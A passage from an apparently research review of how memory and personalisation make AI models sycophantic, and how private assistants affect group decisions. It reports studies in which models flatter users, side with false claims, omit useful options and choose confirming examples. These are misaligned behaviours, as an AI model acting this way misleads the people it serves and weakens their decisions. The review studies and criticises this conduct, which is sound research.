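| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
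|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The changes are in percentage points, so a memory profile raised Gemini from 30% to roughly 75%. However, some of the effect of long conversations is unrelated to the user. Machine-written conversations of the same length, with no details about the student, raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

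To measure perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten political topics. Students rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models access to a student's conversations made no significant difference to the ratings on average.

Tailoring did make a difference when the model guessed the student's politics accurately. Students rated the guess from very inaccurate (−2) to very accurate (+2), and a refusal to guess counted as 0. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with a closer match to the student's views, by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A model whose guess was rated very accurate therefore matched the student's views about a quarter to half a point more closely than one that scored 0.

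That shift is modest, but the task let the model choose which policy to explain, so its answers may have differed in content as well as tone. Jain and colleagues also did not test memory profiles on the political questions, although profiles had the largest effects on agreement.

### Why a short profile can do more than a long history

In three of the five models, a memory profile had a larger effect than the conversations it summarises, even though it contains less information. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, matters more than the profile's contents.

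Fit and position also affect what an assistant tells its user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models under 13 combinations of user profile and prior conversation. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to get an assistant to agree with a particular fictional user. They counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance.

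A one-paragraph profile of that user, placed just before the message, raised the failure rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile changed the rate little. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding between the matching profile and the message, the rise was only 2.4 points, and the technical text alone slightly lowered the rate. This differs from what Jain and colleagues found with machine-written conversations, so extra text does not always make models more agreeable. Memory systems try to supply relevant notes alongside the question, which is close to the arrangement that raised the failure rate most.

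Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined training data as a possible source of the problem. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was warranted. The raters' preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the whole problem. Designers might reduce it by withholding user profiles from the assistant in tasks that call for correcting the user.

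Summarising can also distort what the user and the assistant said. Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user voices a misconception, then asked models a related question. They counted how often models switched to the user's wrong answer after answering correctly without context. On moral questions with widely agreed answers, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it read the whole conversation and 41.2% when it read Mem0's notes. On scientific and medical questions, the rise was smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

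The notes tended to keep the user's belief and omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the switching rate on moral questions was about 42% to 44% whether the assistant had supported the user's misconception or criticised it, but it fell to 6.9% if the user conceded the point. Memory could also improve answers. When the user had been right, it led models to correct most of their own mistakes on the moral questions. In Ana's case, a note might record that she prefers Y but omit the reservation about Y that she mentioned in passing.

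In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found that models also give such notes a great deal of weight. They built 1,700 test items from the long-term dialogues of 20 people and ran six models without memory and with four memory systems. Models lost points for bringing up irrelevant personal details, for wrongly siding with the user, and for giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Every memory system lowered the overall score, by 26% to 61% of its value without memory.

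Just over half of those items tested repetition, so the overall figure is a poor measure of slant. The items on factual sycophancy are more relevant. On these, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting a user's false claims fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system. Hu and colleagues also looked at attention, the weight a model puts on each part of its input, and found that memories received more than twice as much per token as the user's question.

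*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains the test closest to the supplier choice. Some of its items set a remembered preference against evidence, for example a user's favourite laptop against one with better specifications. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the evidence 60% of the time when given the whole dialogue. When it used a memory system, the rate ranged from under 1% to 84%, depending on the system.

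A system can fail this test even when it retrieves the evidence. One called A-Mem, paired with the small model Qwen3-8B, retrieved both the evidence and the preference into the model's context window every time, but the model answered correctly in only 26% of cases.

### What tailored answers leave out

An assistant can also slant an answer by leaving things out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* with an evaluation called PRISK. They ran 13 models with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both.

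The researchers combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 fictional users. For each request, they collected every option that models suggested to any of the users, about 20 per request, and had a model mark which ones would be useful to each user. They then counted how many of those useful options each answer included. Averaged over the 13 models, answers included 81% of the useful options when the model had no user profile and 43% when it had one. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 87% to 34%. Which options disappeared depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health.

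The direction of this result is more certain than its size. A separate regression in the same paper, on 800 answers, puts the effect of a profile at 0.055, which would be only 5.5 percentage points if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Some of the omission may also be because the answers were shorter. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that every assistant it tested except GPT-5.5 systematically shortened its answers when given a user profile, though a shorter answer doesn't necessarily leave out the facts that count against the user's preference.

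In another part of PRISK, Wang and colleagues reversed the user preference stated in a profile, for instance from A to B, and 94.8% of the answers flipped to the opposite side. They used only questions that had already produced sycophantic answers, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary questions. It does show that the stated preference, and not just the presence of a profile, determined which way those answers leaned.

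### Do newer models do this less?

The evidence on more recent models is mixed. GPT 5.1 did not become more agreeable in Jain and colleagues' test. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in the older GPT-4o Mini. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic in general than Sonnet 4.6.

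Results on PRISK, which scores resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100, are less reassuring. A user profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76 to 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49 to 1. These tests partly measure different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted failures to challenge claims that needed challenging, while Wang and colleagues also penalised answers that abandoned a neutral stance for the user's side. A model could learn to correct false statements and still discuss open questions from the user's point of view.

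That explanation is incomplete, because GPT-5.2 often gave in on Bensal and colleagues' moral questions, which had agreed answers. None of these experiments included models from the last months of 2026, so they can't establish how today's best assistants behave.

### Can an assistant adapt its manner and keep the facts?

Personalisation need not involve any of this. Ana's assistant could use terms from her own work, explain only the contract language she finds difficult, and put the comparison in a table because she likes tables, and still present all six merits in her notes. Jain and colleagues argue that an assistant can recognise users' views and still offer criticism or other perspectives. Length and order are harder to adapt safely because they affect which facts a reader sees or remembers.

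In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tried to measure the manner and substance of answers separately. They gave nine models a randomly chosen description of the user, covering traits such as age, education and personality. Another model compared each personalised answer with a generic one. If personalisation had no effect, that model would rate the personalised answer higher on any given quality half the time.

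When users asked for personal advice, personalisation made the models' answers gentler but also more likely to question the user's view of the problem. The personalised answer was more emotionally supportive in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. On moral dilemmas, personalisation made the tone warmer but did not consistently change whom the models blamed.

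In debates, however, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. So a warmer manner can leave the substance unchanged in one kind of conversation but not in another. A team member who asks for help comparing two suppliers is seeking advice, but one who defends Y against the assistant's objections is closer to debating.

Kelley and Riedl's result on advice may also be too favourable for Ana's case. Their descriptions were random and had no particular connection to the question, similar to the mismatched profiles that had little effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. A profile that records Ana's preference for Y would be a harder test.

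Okite, Deng and colleagues, in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, propose a different standard, which requires a personalised answer to be factually accurate and also follow the user's preferences. An assistant that gets a fact wrong to please someone would fail this standard, but an answer that lists four merits of Y and none of X could pass, since everything in it could be accurate.

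When Wang and colleagues tried to remove the slant, the visible signs of tailoring went away much more easily than the omissions. They told models to consider first whether they needed the user's information at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 then almost stopped making irrelevant personal references, and its score on this measure rose from 16 to 91 out of 100. But its answers still contained only 39% of the useful options, up from 31%, compared with 83% when it knew nothing about the user.

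Xiang and colleagues tried a general warning to use memory only when appropriate. The warning improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's handling of conflicts between evidence and preference by about 32 points when the model had the full dialogue, but made it worse at tasks where it should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance.

Bhalla and Gligorić had more success by having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. On contested yes-or-no questions, this brought the effect of wording close to zero in most models, whereas telling them not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired. Because the models gave one-word answers, the results don't show whether a longer explanation would also have kept the facts on both sides.

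### From personal advice to a team decision

All these studies use personal advice, moral and political questions, or questions with a known answer. None gives the user only part of the information that a group needs. In that situation, an assistant that agrees with Ana is right about her notes, so it would pass a test for inappropriate agreement even if its answer leaves out information the group needs.

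The effect on the team depends on whether x1 and x2 stay in the answer and how prominent they are. PRISK's count of useful options comes closest to measuring this, but its models had to generate the options themselves. Ana's assistant would be given all six merits, so it might omit fewer.

Researchers could test this by giving assistants the same notes, varying only what they tell the assistants about Ana's preference, and comparing how many merits of X each answer mentions and how much space it gives them. Even a clear difference between the answers would not show that they change Ana's mind, since she has read the notes herself.

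## Does slanted advice push team members apart or together?

Experiments on slanted answers have had mixed results. In several, people who talked to a sycophantic assistant became more certain of what they already thought. In another, people who leaned opposite ways made more similar choices after talking to an assistant that favoured the side each person already leaned towards. All of these experiments tested people one at a time, so any conclusion about Ana, Ben and Cleo is an inference.

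### Growing surer without learning anything

In Batista and Griffiths' model, a chatbot picks examples to suit the user's hypothesis. The model predicts that individual users become more confident while users as a whole learn nothing.

Suppose a user is trying to guess the rule behind some sets of three numbers. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is a narrow one, "even numbers that go up by two", and a 40% chance that it is a broad one, "any even numbers". Suppose the narrow rule always produces evenly spaced sets such as 8-10-12, and the broad rule does so half the time.

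If she names the narrow rule, the sycophantic chatbot shows her an evenly spaced set. By Bayes' rule, she should now give the narrow rule a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%. A second such set raises that to 86% and a third to 92%. But the chatbot would have shown her these sets whichever rule was true, so they aren't evidence for either rule.

Suppose many users share these starting beliefs, with 60% naming the narrow rule and 40% the broad one. Everyone who names the narrow rule becomes 75% confident in it. Of those who name the broad rule, half see an evenly spaced set and also become 75% confident in the narrow rule, while the other half see some other set and drop to zero. Average confidence in the narrow rule is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 60%, where it started. Users name each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so the chatbot produces the mix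 of examples they already expected, which can't change their beliefs on average.

If the broad rule were true, an unbiased chatbot would show three evenly spaced sets in a row to only one user in eight, and the rest would see the narrow rule fail.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 guessing game. Players saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sets of numbers, and they guessed and rated again after each one. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even, but players tend to guess narrower rules, such as even numbers that go up by two.

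| How the chatbot chose its examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about examples, as with the one Batista and Griffiths had told to confirm guesses. Another version praised the player's thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to show, and 11.8% of its players found the rule.

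The confirming chatbot could support the player's guess without saying anything false, because its examples fit both the guess and the true rule. Examples chosen at random, without regard to the guess, helped the most players, about twice as many as examples chosen to contradict it. Ben's notes are like the random examples in that their content doesn't depend on what Ana thinks.

Players who used the ordinary chatbot became only slightly more confident. The larger effect was that they missed the evidence that would have made them doubt their guesses.

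The comparison is less exact because about 16% of players who saw random examples never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. Even if every dropout counts as a failure, about 25% of the random group found the rule. A more important limit is that every player had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the ordinary one was worse than no help.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar effect on certainty when people discussed something they cared about more. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight turns, people with the endorsing assistant rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right. They were also 10% less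 willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In two other experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Compared with disapproving replies, endorsing ones raised participants' sense of being in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. Neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor its stated source (a person or an AI) made a significant difference to this effect, although participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

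The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Something similar could happen at work if Ana's assistant discussed only her reasons for preferring Y and never suggested that Ben might know something different.

These differences may overstate how much endorsement raises certainty, because endorsement was compared with disapproval, and some of the 25% could come from the disapproving assistant making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no group that thought about the conflict without an assistant. They also had no neutral condition, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

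### Opposite leanings, closer choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who made decisions without an assistant. They recruited about 1,500 US adults and gave each ten of 30 decision tasks from economics and related fields. The tasks included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, deciding how much to give a stranger, and estimating somebody's tax bill.

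After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided straight away. In others they first chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for about three minutes, starting with a ready-made, editable message that described the task and gave their leaning.

The ordinary version of this assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point if the point supported the participant's leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann told another version to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it, the difference rose to 59 percentage points.

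| | Share of the assistant's points that supported the user | Gap between people who leaned opposite ways | Certainty in tasks without a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | none | 1.03 | baseline |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 0.81 | +0.13 |
| More sycophantic assistant | 77% | 1.00 | +0.20 |

The gaps and the changes in certainty are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Without a chat, people who leaned opposite ways made choices that were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each side moving roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

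Most experts did not expect this result. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push the two sides further apart. The survey had asked them about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer.

The convergence was also fairly general. It was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the two sides moved apart with similar significance in only one, which asked how much people would pay for some coffee. Convergence did not differ significantly between moral tasks and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

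The gap with the more sycophantic assistant was statistically indistinguishable from the gap without a chat. The extra slant therefore removed the convergence but did not drive people apart. As in the other experiments, participants stayed closer to their first leaning when the assistant took their side more strongly.

Both versions made people more certain that their final choice was best for them. In tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic version had the larger effect. A person can therefore end up with a more moderate choice and feel surer of it.

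Some of this certainty was justified. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. People became surer of the particular choice they had made, but not significantly more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned towards.

### How users might see past the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which users expect some flattery and allow for it. Two people hold views on a numerical scale, one positive and one negative. The assistant has its own estimate of the right answer, *s*, and shifts it by an amount *b* towards the user's view, so it gives *s* + *b* to the person with the positive view and *s* − *b* to the person with the negative one.

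Each user expects a slant of size *e* and removes it from the message. What remains is *s* + (*b* − *e*) for one and *s* − (*b* − *e*) for the other. Each then averages this with her own view, giving the assistant a weight of *k* and herself a weight of 1 − *k*. If the original gap between their views was *G*, it changes by

*k* × [2(*b* − *e*) − *G*].

When users expect exactly the slant they get, *b* − *e* is zero and the gap shrinks by *kG*. The size of the slant doesn't matter, because both users subtract it and recover the same estimate. If the slant is larger than they expect, they treat the excess as evidence for their own side. The gap grows only if the excess is more than half of *G*.

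For example, suppose the two views are +1 and −1, so *G* = 2, and each user gives the assistant a weight of 0.2. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.6 with the expected slant. It shrinks to 1.8 with a surplus of 0.5, stays at 2 with a surplus of 1, and grows to 2.2 with a surplus of 1.5. The weight of 0.2 is roughly consistent with the experiment, in which the ordinary assistant closed about a fifth of the gap.

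On this account, the more sycophantic assistant removed the convergence because it was more slanted than the chatbots people were used to. Conlon and Schwardmann also report more convergence among participants who used AI at least weekly (0.26 standard deviations) than among the others (0.10). Regular users might be better at allowing for flattery.

However, frequent users might simply give AI more weight. Participants who used AI weekly rated the conversations as more useful, and in the model a larger *k* increases convergence even if nobody gets better at spotting slant. So the difference between frequent and infrequent users is only weak evidence that people discount flattery.

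Cheng and colleagues' results also count against the idea that people reliably correct for an assistant's slant. Many of their participants described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and someone who thinks an assistant is objective has no reason to correct for slant. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not protect them.

Even users who know about the problem may be unable to correct for it fully. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user trying to decide whether a claim was true. In each round, the user voiced an opinion and the chatbot chose between two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picked one at random, while a sycophantic one picked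 whichever best supported the user's opinion.

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that reported only true facts still led some users to become 99% sure of something false, and this happened more often the more sycophantic the chatbot was. Other simulated users knew that the chatbot might flatter them and estimated from its answers how often it did so. Far fewer of these users became sure of something false, but the number was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. They were more vulnerable to selected true facts than to a mixture of true and invented ones, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

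The findings from the simulation and the experiment can both be correct. Conlon and Schwardmann measured averages after chats of about three minutes, while Chandra and colleagues counted the minority of simulated users who ended up badly wrong after a much longer conversation. A team member who discusses a decision with the same assistant for weeks is closer to the simulated user in length of conversation, but real people, unlike the simulated user, are not ideal reasoners.

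### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what information the assistants could give. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, an assistant could explain how tax brackets work or how risky shares are, which many participants would not have known. In the guessing game, the examples were the only useful evidence, and the confirming chatbot chose them to fit the user's guess. Cheng and colleagues' assistant knew only the user's account of the conflict. An assistant seems more likely to move people away from their first view when it has relevant information that they lack.

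The experiments also made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a slanted assistant with no assistant, whereas Batista and Griffiths compared one with chatbots that chose examples differently. A slanted assistant could do better than no assistant and still do worse than an unbiased one. So the guessing game doesn't show that people should avoid assistants, and slant could still do harm despite the convergence result.

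The slant also differed in strength. About 38% of the points that Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant raised went against the user's leaning, whereas the chatbot that confirmed guesses gave its players nothing against their guesses.

A more slanted assistant does not always change people's opinions more, though. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The versions ranged from one told to put accuracy first to one told to put agreement first. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

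Confidence fell more often in discussions with the accuracy-first assistant (13.9%) than in those with the ordinary one (3.6%). With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate effects on opinion, and the overall difference in falling confidence was only borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. But the pattern resembles the results of the guessing game, where players with the ordinary chatbot also had less reason to doubt.

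Participants also rated Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version. So a team member might well choose the assistant that is less likely to make her reconsider.

Several studies suggest that the arguments an assistant presents matter more than its tone. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting points predicted people's choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. When the researchers told the assistant to hold one of these positions, participants' opinions moved towards that position. The assistant's sycophancy was not associated with how much their opinions changed.

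That last result comes from a weak test, because nearly every conversation in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment was sycophantic, which left little variation to compare. Still, it fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm style had no additional effect. For Ana, whether the assistant leaves out x1 and x2 probably matters more than whether it compliments her.

### A team whose members lean different ways

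None of these studies put people into groups or gave participants different facts about the same decision. Applying their findings to teams therefore requires assuming that effects on individual beliefs carry over to group discussion, and that they hold when team members have different information.

In a variation on the supplier choice, Ben thinks x3 is so important that he prefers X, while Ana and Cleo still prefer Y. His disagreement is valuable because groups with dissent tend to talk longer and bring up more facts. If each member first consults an assistant that draws people towards the middle, Ben may arrive less committed to X and give in before he has mentioned x4, in which case the team would agree sooner but with less information.

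The size of the effect in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that most disagreement would remain. If the choices on each side follow a bell curve with the same spread, two people who leaned opposite ways would choose on opposite sides of the midpoint between the two averages about 60% of the time without a chat. After a chat with the ordinary assistant, that would fall to about 57%. Three fewer disagreements per hundred pairs is a small loss for one decision, but it could add up in a team that makes many.

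In a hidden profile, the convergence could be even weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants all read the same task description, and both sides consulted the same models, which drew on the same general knowledge. In their account, people move closer together because the models share an estimate, *s*. Ana's assistant would base its estimate on her notes and Ben's on his, so the two estimates might not bring Ana and Ben closer together. The assistants would share only general knowledge about suppliers.

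A strong slant might preserve useful disagreement by making Ben less likely to give way. This would help the team only if he used the extra time to explain his reasons. If all three just restated their preferences more firmly, Ana and Cleo would outvote him without hearing x4.

### A team whose members all lean the wrong way

In the original example, all three members prefer Y, so there are no opposing sides for an assistant to bring together. But both sides in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved towards the other option. If each team member likewise moved a little towards X, the team might get closer to the right answer.

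That would require an assistant with information its user lacks. We can put the example into Conlon and Schwardmann's model by defining each person's view as the number of merits she knows for X minus the number she knows for Y. Ana's view is 2 − 4 = −2. The correct view, with all the team's facts, is 6 − 4 = +2.

If Ana's assistant has read only her notes, its honest estimate is also −2, so averaging it with hers gives −2 whatever weight she places on the assistant. Even if she corrects exactly for its flattery, she recovers only what was already in her notes. Discounting flattery can help people recover information the assistant has, but this assistant has no information about x3 to x6.

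Ana may still become more confident if she treats the assistant's agreement as independent evidence. If the assistants are also more slanted than their users expect, each member's view will move below −2.

The model is too simple in one respect, because an assistant can change the weight Ana gives a fact as well as add new facts. For example, its training data may include evidence that late deliveries cost firms more than they expect. If x1 concerns delivery, Ana might give it more weight after learning this. Such advice could sometimes lead her to prefer X, but the assistant can't assess the four merits of X that are missing from its information.

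Even an assistant that knew all ten merits might not change her mind by itself. Its estimate would be +2, but if she gave it a weight of 0.2, her view would move only from −2 to −1.2, and she would still prefer Y. She would switch to X only if she gave the assistant's estimate more weight than her own.

A private assistant with only Ana's notes could still improve the meeting. If it behaved like Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant, a fair share of the points it raised would go against Y. In Ana's notes, those points are x1 and x2, and rereading them the night before might make her more likely to mention them. A more sycophantic assistant would probably raise them less often.

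The same conversation might also make her less open to what Ben has to add. The experiments on individuals can't show the net effect, because their participants had no colleagues to inform or listen to.

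## What happens in teams when each member has a private assistant?

In the experiment closest to the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, groups whose members each had a private assistant chose the best option more often than groups without AI, and as often as groups that shared one assistant. But the private assistants did not adapt to their users' views. No published experiment appears to have given each member of a hidden-profile group an assistant that adapts this way, so the evidence from teams is mainly about the effect of private assistants rather than tailored ones.

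### A hiring task with private or shared assistants

Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three strangers choose a new professor from three candidates in an online chat. Each candidate had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten criteria, such as teaching and funding. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw the ratings on four criteria, and each also saw the ratings on two criteria that the others couldn't see. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see before the discussion.

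| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Leading candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

This is easier than the supplier choice, because the members' facts point to different candidates and Member 1's facts point to the right one. But if Member 3 mentions C's exceptional research coverage and forgets A's exceptional collaborations, Member 1 sees A and C tied at three. Member 2 needs the most information from her colleagues, since she can work out that A is best only after hearing all three exceptional ratings for A that they hold.

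Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 46 groups of three to work without AI, 46 to have a private assistant for each member, and 46 to share one assistant. Participants first chose a candidate alone, then chatted for at least five minutes with their information sheets still open, and then voted separately. A group counted as correct, and each member earned a bonus, only if all three voted for the best candidate.

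### How the assistants chose what to send

The assistants could send three kinds of message, each meant to counter a known obstacle to pooling. Summaries were meant to help when there were too many facts to remember, nudges when members said little, and devil's-advocate messages when agreement came too early.

The system checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each of the three options from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. A summary scored higher if members were discussing several criteria at once or asking what they had covered. A nudge scored higher if someone had not spoken in the last eight to ten messages, or had praised a candidate without naming a criterion. Playing devil's advocate scored higher if everybody agreed quickly and without objection. An option lost points if the assistant had used it recently.

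If the highest score was 70 or less, the system sent nothing. Otherwise GPT-5 wrote a message of under 75 words. If a member posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again to avoid interrupting with something out of date.

The assistants had the names of criteria but not the candidates' ratings, so they could use the fact that A was an exceptional teacher only if a member typed it in the chat. The shared assistant also had information about which member knew about which criteria, while a private assistant had only the names of the four common criteria and its own user's two.

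A private devil's-advocate message drew on those two. The assistant was told to name the candidate the group was settling on, pick a rival, and argue for the rival using the criteria its user held. If the group was about to choose B, Member 1's assistant might ask her how A compared on mentorship and teaching, where only she had seen A's exceptional ratings. This message is tailored to what she knows, but it challenges the group's opinion instead of supporting hers.

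### Better decisions with few extra facts

| | No AI | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that voted unanimously for A | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Unshared facts about A that groups mentioned, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repetition of shared facts, compared with no AI | – | 52% less | 38% less (not significant) |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate, compared with no AI | – | 57% more | 59% more |

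Both kinds of assistant improved the decisions by the same amount, about 24 percentage points. But with 46 groups in each condition, either kind could actually be better than the other by as much as about 20 points.

The number of unshared facts rose significantly only with the shared assistant, from an average of 1.7 without AI to 2.3. Groups with private assistants averaged 1.9, which was not significantly different from either figure. So the experiment doesn't establish that shared assistants draw out more facts than private ones, although their average was higher.

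Private assistants roughly halved the repetition of shared facts, after adjusting for how many messages each group sent and how many different facts it mentioned. Without that adjustment, the number of repetitions did not differ significantly between conditions.

More pooling can't explain much of the improvement. Córdova and colleagues worked out whether each member's own sheet and the facts mentioned in the chat were enough to show that A was best. At least two members had enough information in 18 of the groups without AI, 13 of the groups with private assistants and 23 of the groups with a shared one. By this measure, groups with private assistants were slightly less well informed than groups without AI.

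Private groups made better use of the information they had than groups without AI. When at least two members had enough information, 11 of 13 private groups voted unanimously for A, compared with 9 of 18 groups without AI. When one member or none had enough, 15 of 33 private groups still chose correctly, compared with 6 of 28 groups without AI.

The same data allow a rough estimate of how much pooling contributed to the improvement. If the groups with private assistants had succeeded as often as groups without AI in which the same number of members had enough information, about 15 would have been correct, the same as without AI. With the shared assistant, the number would have been between 16 and 17. Since 26 groups were correct in each AI condition, nearly all the improvement came from how groups used their facts. The exact split is uncertain because some of the success rates behind this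 estimate come from fewer than ten groups.

The pattern fits Córdova and colleagues' idea that a private assistant can make a colleague's unwelcome facts more persuasive. In the supplier example, Ana would give those facts more weight (a higher *w*), while *p* would stay about the same.

The summaries are a simpler possible explanation. Almost every participant with an assistant received at least one, and the instructions to GPT-5 included an example summary that listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far. Because the best candidate was defined as the one with the most exceptional ratings, such a summary gave the group much of the count it needed. A tally would be less decisive for a team choosing a real supplier, because no rule makes every merit count equally.

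The assistants may also have helped by getting members to agree. Groups with either kind of assistant were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group in which two members chose A and one chose B counted as a failure. Seven groups across the experiment voted unanimously for A even though no member had enough information to know A was best. They may have guessed, or someone may have persuaded the others with a vague remark about A's many strengths.

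Participants liked the private assistants less than the shared one, which they rated higher on all eight survey questions, significantly so on seven. The difference was largest for the feeling of collaborating with the assistant, at just over half a point on a five-point scale. One person with a private assistant disliked that it "had different responses for every group member", and another wished that everyone had received the same messages. Even helpful private messages can leave a member unsure what her colleagues are reacting to.

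### From these assistants to Ana's

The result is evidence that private assistants do not harm pooling simply by being private. But the assistants in the experiment had several advantages over the one Ana consults the evening before her meeting.

The assistants in the experiment read the whole discussion, so they could repeat a colleague's fact or notice that nobody had objected. Ana's assistant cannot do either before the meeting. The experiment's assistants also were not told to consider their users' preferences, and one of their three functions was to argue against an emerging agreement. Participants formed their first opinions without AI, so the experiment didn't test whether an assistant could make someone surer of the wrong option before she met her colleagues.

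This kind of assistant might still do well in Ana's team. Ana, Ben and Cleo would agree on Y almost at once, which would raise the devil's-advocate score. Ana's assistant would then ask about X on the points where only she has information, leading her to x1 and x2. Córdova and colleagues did not test a group whose members all favour the same wrong option, and they note that such a group would make the task harder.

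An assistant may help strangers who type short messages for a median of under eight minutes more than it would help colleagues who meet in a room. In Córdova and colleagues' typed discussions, only a third of the groups in which one member's facts favoured A succeeded without AI, while 56.5% succeeded with it. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' face-to-face discussions, 62% of the groups in which one member favoured the best candidate from the start succeeded without AI. The tasks and the definitions of success differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

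Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because someone in the group never cast a final vote. The finding should be replicated, since the larger experiment in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* found that AI facilitation increased information sharing without significantly improving decisions.

### When colleagues can't see each other's AI output

A team whose members start with identical facts could still end up with unshared ones if their private assistants tell them different things.

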